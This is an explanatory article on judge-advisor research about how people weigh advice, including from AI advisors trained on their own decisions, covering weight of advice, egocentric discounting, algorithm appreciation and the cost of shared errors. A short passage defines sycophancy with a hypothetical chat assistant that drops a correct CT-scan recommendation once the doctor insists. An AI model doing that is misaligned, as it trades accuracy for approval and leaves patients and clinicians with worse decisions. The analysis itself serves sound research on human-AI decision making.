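# When an AI advisor merely agrees with its human, and how to measure useful disagreement

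## What an advisor is for, and why agreement alone changes nothing

An AI advisor gives a person an estimate or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Hospitals, schools and public offices increasingly use such systems. Psychologists were studying advice long before that, and their standard terms are *judge* for the person who makes the final decision and *advisor* for the person or machine that gives the judge an opinion first.

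Suppose a doctor sees a patient with a cough, a fever and a shadow on the chest X-ray. She diagnoses pneumonia and decides on antibiotics. Her hospital has trained an AI on several thousand of her past decisions, and it also recommends antibiotics, so she prescribes them, as she would have done without it. The patient recovers if she is right, but if the shadow is a tumour, she and the AI have both missed it.

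The doctor's *unaided decision* is the one she would have made on her own. Advice can improve on it by changing the decision. It can also help by changing only how sure she is, since her confidence affects other choices, such as whether to order a CT scan or ask a colleague to look at the film. But the change in confidence has to be correct. Agreement should make her surer only if the AI would have been less likely to agree had she been wrong, and an AI built to reproduce her decisions would probably have agreed either way. If she skips the scan because of that agreement, the patient is worse off than if she had never consulted the AI.

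Apart from any effect on confidence, then, the gain has to come from cases where the advisor and the judge's unaided decision differ, which never happens if an AI matches the doctor on every patient. When there are only two options and one is right, each difference is either a *useful disagreement*, where the advisor is right and the judge's unaided decision is wrong, or a *harmful disagreement*, where the reverse is true.

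### The judge-advisor experiment

Most of what psychologists know about advice comes from one laboratory procedure, the judge-advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017) recounts that they felt there was a gap between research on group decisions, which mostly looked at equal partners, and research on individual decisions, which left other people out. Neither fits someone consulting a lawyer or a manager consulting staff, where one person decides and the others only contribute. Sniezek and Buckley wanted to separate the effect of the advice from everything else that passes between two people.

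The experiment usually has three steps. *Belief Revision and Delusions* (Kaliuzhna, Chambon and colleagues, 2012) gives a clear example, with questions such as what year Marilyn Monroe died.

1. The judge answers alone and writes down a year. This is the first estimate.
2. The judge reads the year that somebody else gave. This is the advice.
3. The judge gives a final estimate, which may or may not differ from the first.

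Kaliuzhna and colleagues, like many experimenters, also asked for a confidence rating before and after the advice. Their study compared patients with schizophrenia to healthy volunteers, and the volunteers' results show that advice can improve a judge's estimates when it differs from them and is more accurate. Over 35 questions, the volunteers' first estimates were off by 28.2 years on average, the advice by 12.3, and their estimates after reading the advice by 15.8.

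When researchers in these experiments recruit people as advisors, Treffenstädt notes, the advisors usually write down their estimates and the experimenter passes them to the judge, with no conversation. In many other studies, the advice is a number generated by a computer or left by an earlier participant. This makes it easy to replace the advisor with an algorithm. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) describes a study in which general practitioners read realistic descriptions of patients, estimated the probability of cancer, saw a cancer-risk algorithm's estimate and then revised their own. Their situation is that of the doctor in the opening example, with the important difference that nobody had built the algorithm to imitate the doctors it advised.

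The procedure's limits apply to anything measured with it. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies, about 82% of which used laboratory experiments. Judges in these experiments typically work alone, decide within minutes, get advice whether or not they want it, and will never meet the advisor. These conditions differ from those of a doctor who has used the same system for two years.

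Asking for a first estimate may also affect the result. *The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice* (Joaquin, 2023) reports an investment experiment in which people who saw an algorithm's advice before deciding were less prone to underreact to new information than people who decided first and saw the advice afterwards. The second group stayed close to the number they had committed to. But without a first estimate, there is no record of the unaided decision, so we can't tell whether the advice changed it.

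*Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, which uses the same framework, also specifies that the advisor's estimate is "provided independently". This assumption matters a good deal for AI, because an AI trained on the judge's own past decisions violates it. An experimenter can still run all three steps with such an AI, but the judge is then partly consulting her own past decisions.

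### Weight of advice, and where it stops working

The usual way to express how much a judge used the advice is the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance between first estimate and advice that the judge travels:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives the example of a judge who first estimates 150, reads advice of 163, and settles on 155. The judge has moved 5 of the 13 points toward the advice, for a score of 5/13, or 0.38. The final answer is therefore a mixture of 38% advice and 62% first estimate. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, one who meets it halfway scores 0.5, and one who adopts it outright scores 1. Scores fall outside that range when a judge moves away from the advice or overshoots it, which Løhre and Halkjelsvik estimate happens in perhaps less than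 5% of cases. Average scores in laboratory studies are usually below 0.5. Researchers use the same formula for machine advisors, as in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*.

The formula measures how much the advice influenced the judge, not whether it helped. In the example, the weight of advice is 0.38 whatever the true value is. If the true value is 158, moving from 150 to 155 improved the estimate, and the judge should have gone further. If it is 140, the first estimate was already too high, and the same move made it worse.

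The formula has a more serious problem when the advisor agrees with the judge. If the judge's first estimate is 150 and the advice is also 150, the bottom of the fraction is zero and the formula has no value. A judge who trusts the advisor completely and a judge who never read the advice will both give 150 as their final answer, so we can't tell from that answer whether a judge used the advice.

Researchers usually exclude trials in which the advice matches the judge's first estimate. Phillips, Weidemann and colleagues (2025), in *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, asked 177 people to judge the age and trustworthiness of faces, then showed them the average judgment of an earlier group. They removed every trial in which the two matched, which was 2.6% of the age trials and 1.0% of the trustworthiness trials. Losing so few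 trials hardly matters. But if the advisor is an AI trained to predict the judge, matching trials could be most of the data, and a researcher who followed the usual exclusion rule would discard the cases that make up most of the working relationship.

A different way of averaging does not help. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a study of how people weigh advice from a personal AI, also excludes cases with a zero denominator when it averages individual weights. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) adds a second method, which avoids the division by fitting a single weight *w* to all rounds at once, choosing the *w* that makes the sum of

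[final − first − *w* × (advice − first)]²

as small as possible. Before any limits on *w* come in, the answer is an average of the individual weights in which each round counts in proportion to the square of the gap between advice and first estimate. A round with a gap of 10 counts a hundred times as much as a round with a gap of 1. A round with no gap counts for nothing.

Some experimenters rule out agreement when they measure whether people accept advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants chose among options of which two were better than the rest. During the first tasks, the AI confirmed good choices and corrected poor ones. In the last two tasks, where the researchers measured acceptance, the AI always recommended a top option that the participant had not picked. This gave every participant a suggested change to accept or refuse, even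 those whose own choice was just as good.

For decisions that are not numbers, such as whether to treat a patient, the common measure errs in the opposite direction. Treffenstädt reports that researchers usually count the proportion of decisions in which the judge's final choice matched the advice. If the doctor's AI agrees with her unaided decision on 95 patients out of 100 and she overrules it on the other five, she scores 95% for taking advice without ever changing her mind. Her score measures only how often the AI matched her own decisions, so a hospital could not cite such a figure as evidence that its doctors were using the system.

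Agreement does raise confidence. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015), 27 students estimated the distances between European capitals. They believed their advice came from a person who had ranked seventh out of a hundred at the same task, but a computer generated it by raising or lowering each student's first estimate by 5% to 75%. When the advice was only 5% away, students kept their first estimate about 80% of the time, giving the advice a weight of zero, yet they became more confident. This gain in confidence disappeared once the advice was about 35 to 40% away.

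The advice in that experiment was the student's own estimate with a small change, so it added no information about the distance from Madrid to Warsaw or any other distance, yet it still reassured the students. Their reaction was reasonable, because they had every reason to think a skilled stranger had independently reached a similar answer. A doctor whose AI has learned from her own decisions is in much the same situation, and she too may not know that the advice reflects her own judgment. The sample was small and no advice matched a first estimate exactly, so extending the result from very close advice to identical advice is an inference, though a small one.

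Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2008), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, found something similar with several advisors at once. People judged more accurately after reading independent opinions but were more confident after reading dependent ones that agreed. Wanzel, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt later pointed out that the dependent opinions in that study were also closer to people's own first estimates, so either the consensus or the closeness could have raised confidence. An AI modelled on its user also gives opinions close to the user's own.

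### What "trained on human decisions" can mean

People use this phrase for systems with quite different training targets, and the target determines what it means when the AI agrees.

The doctor's AI is trained only on her cases and what she did in each, and its developers judge it by how well it predicts what she will do next. Training therefore rewards it for copying her habitual mistakes too. If she regularly prescribes too low a dose, a version that recommended the proper dose would score worse in training than one that copied her.

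A hospital could instead buy a model of many experts. Several specialists label each case (for example, several radiologists mark the same X-ray), and the model learns to predict their labels. The doctor in the example may not have been one of them. When the model disagrees with her, she learns that her reading is unusual among specialists, which is useful to know, though the specialists can be wrong too.

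Chat assistants are also trained on ratings. People score the model's answers or pick the better of two, and training shifts the model towards answers that get good ratings. The human decision in this data judges the answer and may have little to do with any patient. A rater may prefer an answer because it is correct, because it is clear, or because it fits what the rater already thought.

Developers can combine these approaches, for example by training an assistant on ratings and then on a hospital's own records. None of them uses what actually happened to the patient as the training target unless somebody adds that separately.

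### Four terms for what can go wrong and right

*Sycophancy* is shifting an answer towards what the user believes or wants to hear when the evidence does not support the shift. The doctor's AI is not sycophantic in this sense, because it had no information about what she thought of this patient. Its answer matches hers because it was trained on her habits. A chat assistant would be sycophantic if it recommended a CT scan and then withdrew the recommendation when she replied that she was sure it was pneumonia, because her certainty is not evidence about the shadow.

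*Contrarianism* is opposing the user's view because it is the user's view, regardless of the evidence. If a developer rewarded an AI for every disagreement because agreement changes nothing, they would be training it to be contrarian.

*Shared errors* are cases that judge and advisor both get wrong, or errors that lean in the same direction. They limit what even an honest advisor can add. Løhre and Halkjelsvik explain that averaging two estimates works best when their errors are independent, and helps less if, say, both estimates are too high.

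*Complementarity* means that the human and the AI together decide better than either does alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines this formally by comparing the errors of the human alone, the AI alone and the human assisted by the AI on the same set of cases. There is complementarity if the assisted error is strictly smaller than both of the others. If an AI reproduces a doctor's decisions exactly, its error equals hers, and the assisted error is also the same whichever recommendation she follows, so the condition fails. The test is purely relative, so a weak doctor and a weak AI can pass it if they make fewer mistakes together than either makes alone.

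## How people treat advice that differs from their own view

An advisor that disagrees with the judge can help only if the judge gives the disagreement some weight. In experiments, people usually give it some weight, but less than its accuracy warrants, because they give more to their own view. Psychologists call this *egocentric discounting*.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, measured it with questions such as when the Suez Canal opened. In his sample question, a student first answers 1905 and then reads that another student answered 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so the first student would do best to move 36 of the 75 years towards the advice. For any question of this kind,

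best weight = (true value − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

which comes to 0.48 here. Going about halfway works well because the two guesses lie on opposite sides of the truth, so their errors largely cancel. Neither student has to be an expert.

Thirty undergraduates answered 15 such questions, and Yaniv paid them a small bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate than average. A computer picked the advice at random from estimates that 50 similar students had given earlier, so the advisors were about as accurate as the judges, with average errors of 50 and 56 years. The judges gave the advice an average weight of only 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5. The best weight averaged 0.44, but finding it requires knowing the right answers, which no judge does, so it measures the shortfall only roughly. In the Suez example, a weight of 0.27 would take the student to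 1885, still 16 years out.

The advice still reduced the students' average error by about a fifth, from 56.2 years to 44.8, even though it was a single guess by someone no better informed than they were.

### The size of the discount

Later experiments give a somewhat higher figure. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 39% of the way towards the advice. The usual benchmark is 50%, which suits two independent estimates of similar quality. The true average may be lower, because tests for publication bias suggested that some studies in which people gave advice little weight were missing. The age, gender and national culture of the people receiving advice made no detectable difference, though very few studies included children or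 people over 65.

Information about the advisor made the clearest difference. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description suggested it was low quality, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality, for example because the advisor was an expert. Even 48% is too low if the advisor knows more than the judge, because the right weight is then above 50%.

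The gap between 32% and 37% is small. Bailey and colleagues treat it as no difference in their discussion, although it is just statistically significant in their regression model (p = 0.037). Either way, people are almost as cautious with an advisor they know nothing about as with one they have reason to think is poor.

Advisors can also build a reputation over repeated advice. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured the weight people gave to advice in three studies and their willingness to pay for it in a fourth. Participants gave more weight to good advice than to poor advice, but discounted both. They formed an opinion of an advisor quickly and revised it unevenly, which suggested to Yaniv and Kleinberger that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain. If the same holds for a doctor and her hospital's AI, a few conspicuous mistakes in the first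 month could reduce the AI's influence on her, and many good recommendations afterwards would not fully restore it.

### Advice that is far from the judge's view

A doctor who suspects pneumonia may accept advice that it is a different kind of pneumonia more easily than advice that it is cancer, which is further from the original diagnosis. In numerical experiments, the equivalent is the distance between the advice and the person's first estimate.

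Yaniv varied this distance in a second study, with 48 people and 24 questions. For each question, the computer chose an earlier participant's estimate that was near the judge's own, further away or very far from it. The average distances were 24, 50 and 94 years. Among the half of the judges who were more accurate at the start, the weight of advice fell from 0.33 to 0.27 to 0.17 as the distance grew. For the less accurate half, the weights were 0.44, 0.53 and 0.49, with no clear trend.

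Yaniv suggests that people who know the subject take a large gap as a sign that the advisor is wrong, while people who know little are more willing to suspect themselves. The experts' inference is partly reasonable, because the first estimates of the more accurate half were off by 35 years on average, so a suggestion 94 years away was probably the worse guess. But the same habit would lead an experienced doctor to give the least weight to an AI's objection in the rare case where her own diagnosis was badly wrong.

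People can give distant advice less weight and still move further towards it. For the more accurate judges, multiplying average distance by average weight gives a shift of roughly 8 years towards near advice and 16 years towards the most distant. *The Effect of Distance and External Cues on Advice Taking* (2021) also reports that people shifted further as distance grew but covered a smaller share of the gap when the advice was far away.

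Across six experiments, Schultze and colleagues found that people gave little weight to advice very close to their own view, more to moderately distant advice, and less again to distant advice. Yaniv's near advice was probably not close enough to show the initial rise in weight.

People with several advisors can ignore the opinions they find too far from their own and still feel that they have listened. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007) asked 170 students to estimate historical dates, showed them the estimates of two, four or eight other students, and then asked for final estimates. The researchers compared these final estimates with the results of simple rules, such as taking the average or the median of all the opinions. With four or eight advisors, the rules that best matched the students' final estimates were versions of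 "egocentric trimming", which means removing the one or two opinions furthest from your own and averaging the rest. With two advisors, the median fitted slightly better.

The students' error still fell by 27% with two advisors, 28% with four and 33% with eight, but taking the median would have been more accurate in every condition. With four or eight advisors, removing the opinions furthest from the group's consensus worked about as well as the median. The students' mistake was to measure distance from their own estimates, because someone whose own estimate is the outlier will then discard the opinions that could have corrected it.

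In a second experiment by Yaniv and Milyavsky, 75 people each received one near and one far opinion, which the computer had constructed from their first estimates. For 71% of people, their own first estimate best predicted their final answers. The near advice was the best predictor for 28%, and the far advice for 1%.

### Keeping, adopting and compromising

Judges who treat advice quite differently can have the same average weight. The average is 0.3 for a judge who moves 30% of the way towards the advice on every question, for one who ignores it on 40% of questions and goes exactly halfway on the rest, and for one who adopts it outright on three questions out of ten and ignores it on the other seven.

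Individual responses to advice vary widely. In Yaniv's first study, 58% of the weights were 0.3 or lower, 22% were 0.7 or higher, and the remaining 20% fell in between. In Yaniv and Milyavsky's first experiment, people kept their first estimate unchanged on 38% to 40% of questions, whether they heard from two advisors or eight. Those first estimates were exactly right less than 5% of the time.

Findings like these led some researchers to divide people into those who choose between their own estimate and the advice and those who average the two. Himmelstein and Budescu turned this distinction into a two-step model. The judge first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and a judge who compromises then decides how far to move. The model lets researchers see which step a result comes from. When they reanalysed the data of Schultze and colleagues, Himmelstein and Budescu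 found that advice very close to the judge's own estimate got little weight because people declined it outright, while the general preference for one's own estimate showed up in how far people moved when they compromised.

*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, 2026), the largest analysis of this kind, applied the two-step model to over 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was relatively rare. But the studies and the people in them varied widely, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. An average weight on advice therefore describes any particular person poorly, and experimenters who report one should also report how often people kept their first answer.

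The distinction matters more when a decision allows no compromise. A doctor can choose a dose between her own figure and the AI's, but if they disagree about whether to operate, she has to choose one or the other.

### Why judges favour their own estimates

Yaniv attributes this to judges knowing their own reasons but not the advisor's. The student who answered 1905 may half-remember a photograph of steamships in the canal, but she has no idea why somebody else answered 1830. She has more evidence in mind for her own number, so she stays closer to it. In his first study, the more accurate half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20 and the less accurate half 0.33, which fits this explanation because people who know more can think of more reasons. But this is weak support, because well-informed people also need advice less, so a perfectly sensible judge would show the same pattern.

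Another possibility is that people believe their judgment is better than other people's. *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012) objects that judges give more weight to better advice and rely on advice more when they know less, which this belief doesn't by itself predict. But a judge could do both and still give her own estimate a fixed amount of extra weight, so the objection doesn't rule the belief out.

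Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, compared the two explanations directly and found that neither adequately accounted for the extra weight people gave themselves. Participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimates but averaged when combining other people's estimates, even though they had received identical feedback about how accurate the estimates had been in the past. So people can average, but something about owning one of the estimates stops them.

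In the thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, Jaquiery questions whether discounting advice is a mistake. Jaquiery accepts that people in these experiments would earn more by taking more advice. But outside the laboratory, advisors can be careless, self-interested or dishonest, and trusting them too much can do great harm. A general habit of favouring one's own information could be sensible there, and people may bring it into the experiments.

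One of Jaquiery's experiments tested whether people adjust this caution to the advisor. Participants estimated the dates of events with advice from two advisors. The computer generated both advisors' suggestions in the same way, but the instructions described one as always giving its best advice and the other as sometimes trying to mislead. Participants rated each piece of advice for honesty before answering. Even when they rated advice as honest, they gave it more weight if it came from the "always honest" advisor (0.67) than from the "sometimes deceptive" one (0.48).

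The experiment was small, with 17 people in the analysis, but it repeated the result of an earlier study with the same design. It shows that suspicion about motives lowers the weight people give to advice. It doesn't show whether such suspicion explains discounting in ordinary experiments, where nobody has suggested that the advisor might lie. The weight of 0.67 for an honest advisor may also have been too low, since the advice was off by about 8 years on average and the participants' first estimates by about 19.

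Probably no single cause explains how people treat advice that differs from their own view, and different causes call for different remedies. If people don't know the advisor's reasons, the advisor should explain itself. If they doubt its motives, its explanation may not help much, and a record of past accuracy might do more.

### Two ways to reduce the discount

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel tried preventing judges from forming their own opinion. In their first study, 67 students estimated the calories in various foods. Half saw the name of the food, gave an estimate, read five other people's estimates and then answered again. The other half saw only a letter, such as "D", in place of the name, along with six estimates from people who had known the name.

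The students who knew less made better final estimates, which were off by 66.0 calories on average, against 76.2 for those who knew the food. The informed students kept their first answer in 52.5% of cases. They had six opinions to work with, counting their own, but were only about as accurate as the average of two opinions picked at random. A plain average of all six would have been off by about 55 calories, less than either group's error.

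In a second study, nobody had to write down a first estimate, and the result was almost the same (66.1 calories against 76.0). Knowing the name of the food was enough to make people favour some opinions over others. This counts against the idea that people stick to a number only because they have committed to it in writing.

The third study by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel tested a procedure closer to one a doctor could use, since a doctor needs to know who the patient is before recommending treatment. People first estimated a food's calories from the advice alone, then learned the food's name and could change their answer. They changed it about 80% of the time, yet their average error stayed low, at 66.2 calories, compared with 78.2 for people who had known the name from the start. Their confidence rose from 44% to 60% when they learned the name, but their accuracy did not improve.

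The participants were amateurs judging calories with the help of several equally informed amateurs. A specialist's own reading of an X-ray is worth much more than a student's guess about the calories in rice, and a judge who starts from the advice has less to check it against if it is wrong. Starting from the advice also leaves no record of the judge's unaided decision.

The other remedy keeps that record. In *When guessing what another person would say is better than giving your own opinion* (2012), Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel had people give a first estimate and read the advice, then asked some for their best final estimate and others for the estimate another judge would give. Those who answered as another judge relied much less on their own first opinion, weighted the available opinions more equally and were more accurate. A hospital could try this by having the doctor record her diagnosis,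 read the AI's recommendation and then say what a colleague given the same two opinions would conclude. This adds only one question, but the result comes from students' estimates and would need to be tested in diagnosis.

### When the advice comes from a machine

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's than to identical advice labelled as other people's. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then read an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. Those who thought an algorithm had produced the estimate gave it a weight of 0.45, and those who thought it came from other people gave it 0.30. The difference was similar for forecasts of song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and for guesses about whether two people would be attracted to each other (0.38 against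 0.26). Researchers had long assumed that people would discount a machine's advice even more than a person's. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers on average expected the opposite of what it found.

The preference for algorithmic advice weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than between an algorithm's and another person's. National security professionals, who make forecasts regularly, relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Himmelstein and Budescu later reanalysed the data and found that the algorithm label made people more likely to adopt the advice outright, rather than making them move further towards it when they compromised.

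These experiments took place before most people had used a chat assistant. When Logg and colleagues asked people to define an algorithm, the most common answers described mathematics or calculation. Someone who has seen an AI invent a reference may think of something different, so the 2019 figures are better evidence about attitudes to calculation than to current AI.

*Seeing Things Differently* (Kumar, Tham and Steyvers, 2025) labeled the advisor "AI" and also gave participants a good reason to take its advice. Participants estimated how many objects were in a pictured jar. They then saw the advisor's estimate for the same jar and an empty jar showing the angle from which the advisor had looked. Some angles make counting much easier. From above, you can count upright cylinders by their ends, but a stack of flat disks is easier to count from the side. In an earlier experiment, 200 people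 could mostly tell which view would be more useful.

People used this knowledge, giving the advice more weight when the advisor had the better view, whether they thought the advisor was a human or an AI. The comparison between the two views predicted the weight better than either the judge's or the advisor's view alone. Even so, people generally shifted toward the advice less than they should have. Similarly, an AI might have a better view than a doctor if it has read ten years of scans and she has seen only the latest. This experiment suggests that telling her so would make her take its objections more seriously, though perhaps still not seriously enough.

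Kumar and colleagues told 200 of the participants that the advisor was human and 75 that it was an AI. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.38 to 0.39 when told it came from a human and 0.46 to 0.49 when told it came from an AI, depending on the shape of the objects. All the advice actually came from people in an earlier experiment, so the higher weight reflects the participants' expectations of AI and doesn't measure how well an AI counts objects in jars.

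### Influence and accuracy

Participants gave more weight to advice labeled as coming from an AI, but this did not noticeably improve their estimates. On Kumar and colleagues' logarithmic scale, average error fell by 0.03 for cylinders, 0.05 for disks and 0.02 for spheres, whether participants thought the advisor was a human or an AI. Because the published figures are rounded, there could be a small difference, but not a large one.

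In Yaniv's first study, most of the gain in accuracy came from considering a second opinion at all, so giving advice more weight may add little. He calculated that if the students had raised the weight of advice by 0.17 on every question, enough to close the average gap between their actual and best weights, their estimates would have been only 3% to 6% more accurate. That difference was not statistically significant.

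Giving weight to uninformative advice barely improves accuracy. In Yaniv's third study, the computer made up the advice by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years from each person's own estimate, half the time towards the truth and half the time away from it. The 76 participants didn't know this, and on average gave the advice weights of between 0.23 and 0.38, similar to those for real advice. Their average error fell from 65.6 years to 63.4, which was not a significant improvement. In the first study, participants gave advice similar weights and their accuracy improved by about 20%, because the advice came from other people who had thought about the question independently.

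Bailey and colleagues conclude from their meta-analysis that people respond to how accurate an advisor seems rather than how accurate the advice is, but their analysis doesn't support so strong a claim. When the researchers examined actual accuracy alone, it predicted how much weight people gave advice. They left it out of their combined model because they could code it for only 35% of the effect sizes. The experiments with changed labels don't depend on that model, because they found that people weighted advice of the same quality differently depending on its label.

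Weight of advice measures only how much advice influences people, so a developer could raise it without improving the recommendations. It might rise if the developer called the system an AI, described it as an expert, or kept its suggestions moderately different from the doctor's own view.

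## What agreement and disagreement are worth when errors are shared

How much weight advice deserves depends on how accurate the advisor is and whether the advisor tends to be wrong about the same things as the person being advised. A doctor may learn her AI's accuracy from a validation study, but she can't learn from that figure whether the AI tends to be wrong about the same patients she is. So two equally accurate AIs can differ greatly in how useful they are to her.

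### Estimates on either side of the truth

If the true value is 100, a judge who estimates 90 is off by 10 and an advisor who estimates 120 is off by 20, so their average error is 15. The average estimate is 105, which is off by only 5, because the errors partly cancel, as they did in the Suez Canal example. If the judge had estimated 110 instead, the errors would still be 10 and 20, but the average estimate would be 115, which is off by 15. Averaging would then be no better than picking one of the estimates at random.

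Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, say that two estimates *bracket* the truth when they fall on either side of it. If two judges ever bracket the truth over a series of questions, averaging their estimates gives a smaller mean error than the average judge's. If they never do, the mean error is the same. Averaging is therefore expected to do at least as well as picking a judge at random, but it can still do worse than the better judge. If the truth is 100 and the estimates are 99 and 120, the average is off by 9.5, while the better estimate is off by only 1. When two estimates bracket the truth, their average beats the better one only if the larger error is less than three times the smaller.

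Many people in Larrick and Soll's experiments thought that averaging two estimates would leave an error as large as a typical judge's. Fewer people made this mistake when the estimates often fell on opposite sides of the truth, or when it was easy to see that they did. The belief would be correct for two people who always erred in the same direction.

### When to average and when to choose

Soll and Larrick modelled the choice between averaging two estimates and keeping only the one that seems better. Their model, as Bednarik and Schultze (2015) describe it in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, has three inputs: the difference in ability between judge and advisor, the judge's chance of detecting that difference, and how much information the two estimates have in common. Averaging is more accurate in most cases. Choosing is more accurate when one person is much better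 and the judge can easily tell which, and its advantage grows when the two share a bias, because averaging doesn't remove it. If both overestimate by 10 on average, the average of their estimates will also be 10 too high on average.

If the judge's and advisor's estimates are independent and unbiased, averaging them is more accurate than using the judge's alone unless the advisor's average squared error is more than three times the judge's, so averaging helps even when the advisor is fairly poor.

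Bednarik and Schultze add a third option: giving the more accurate person more weight without ignoring the other. If the judge's average squared error is three times the advisor's, the advice should get a weight of 75%. They also calculate how much accuracy the judge loses by misjudging who is better. Suppose a judge and an advisor are equally accurate, but the judge believes her own average squared error is only a third of the advisor's. She will give the advice a weight of 25% instead of 50%. By Bednarik and Schultze's formula, her average squared error still falls by 37.5%, compared with 50% if she had weighted the two estimates equally. If she had kept only her own estimate, believing it was better, her error would not have fallen.

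A weight of 25% is close to the 27% that Yaniv's students gave, so this calculation helps explain why egocentric discounting reduced their accuracy so little. But the calculation holds only if the errors are independent.

### The best weight when errors correlate

An AI that learned from the judge's decisions is unlikely to make errors independent of the judge's, so the formula must include their correlation. Let j and a be the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the judge's and the advisor's errors, and let r be the correlation between those errors. r is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion. We also assume that neither the judge's nor the advisor's estimates run too high or too low on average.

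If the judge moves a share w of the way towards the advice, the average squared error of her final estimate is

(1 − w)²j² + w²a² + 2w(1 − w)rja

The last term is the cost of shared errors. Differentiating with respect to w and setting the result to zero gives

best w = (j² − rja) / (j² + a² − 2rja)

With r = 0, this becomes j² / (j² + a²), which is Bednarik and Schultze's formula. The table applies the full version to a judge whose typical error is 1 and an advisor whose typical error is 1.25.

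| Correlation between errors | Best weight on advice | Typical error at the best weight | Typical error after going halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| 0.9 | −0.40 | 0.97 | 1.10 |

If their errors are independent, this advisor can reduce the judge's typical error by 22%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the best weight for the same advisor is zero, and a judge who averages the advisor's estimate with her own increases her typical error by 7%. The average weight of 39% that Bailey and colleagues found in their meta-analysis would be right for independent errors but much too high at this correlation.

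A simple example shows why the weight falls to zero. Suppose a judge bases her estimate on 25 equally reliable clues and her advisor has only 16 of them. Typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of clues, so the advisor's is 25% larger than the judge's, and the correlation between their errors is 0.8. The advisor knows nothing that the judge doesn't. Their estimates differ only because the advisor lacks nine of her clues, so she can learn nothing about her own error from the difference. The same would be true for a doctor whose AI advisor reproduced her estimates with random slips added.

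The weight is negative at a correlation of 0.9 because this advisor exaggerates the judge's errors. When she is 10 too high, the advisor is 11.25 too high on average, so she would do best to move away from the advice. In practice she could hardly use this, because she would need to know the correlation very precisely. If it were 0.7, she should instead move 15% of the way towards the advice.

If judge and advisor are equally accurate, the best weight for the advice is one half however correlated their errors are, but the benefit shrinks as the correlation rises. Averaging reduces the typical error by 29% when the errors are independent and by 5% when they correlate at 0.8. A judge can therefore give advice the right weight and still gain little from it.

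### Yes-or-no decisions

When a decision allows no compromise, such as whether to operate, what matters is how often the doctor and the AI are both wrong about the same patient.

Suppose the judge's unaided decisions are right 70% of the time and the advisor is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right in 56% of cases (0.7 × 0.8) and both are wrong in 6% (0.3 × 0.2). They disagree in the other 38%, with the advisor right in 24% and the judge in 14%. If their mistakes aren't independent, both could be wrong in anywhere from 0% to 20% of cases with the same two accuracies.

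| Both wrong | They disagree | Advisor right when they disagree | Both right when they agree | At least one is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 6% (independent) | 38% | 63% | 90% | 94% |
| 15% | 20% | 75% | 81% | 85% |
| 20% | 10% | 100% | 78% | 80% |

If the judge and the AI are both wrong in 15% of cases, they disagree a little over half as often as they would if their mistakes were independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence that the judge is right. She is right 70% of the time before she hears the advice. When the AI agrees with her, that rises to 90% if their mistakes are independent, but only to 81% if both are wrong in 15% of cases. If the AI always copied her, its agreement would leave her accuracy at 70%.

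The last column shows the best accuracy the pair could reach, which falls from 94% to 85%. To reach it, the judge would have to know whom to follow every time they disagreed. If she knows only that the advisor is more accurate overall, her best policy is to always follow the advisor, which gives 80% accuracy in every row. To do better, she needs more information, such as how sure she was or what kind of case it is.

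The middle column could mislead a hospital comparing two systems. An objection from the advisor with more shared errors is more likely to be right (75% against 63%), but that advisor raises a correct objection in only 15 cases out of 100, compared with 24 for the independent advisor. Its percentage is higher because it also makes fewer wrong objections, 5 instead of 14.

### The marginal value of advice

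Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define a measure that covers both numerical estimates and yes-or-no decisions. The *marginal value* of advice is how much better decisions can become when the advice is added to everything the judge already knows:

marginal value = lowest expected loss with the judge's information − lowest expected loss with the judge's information and the advice

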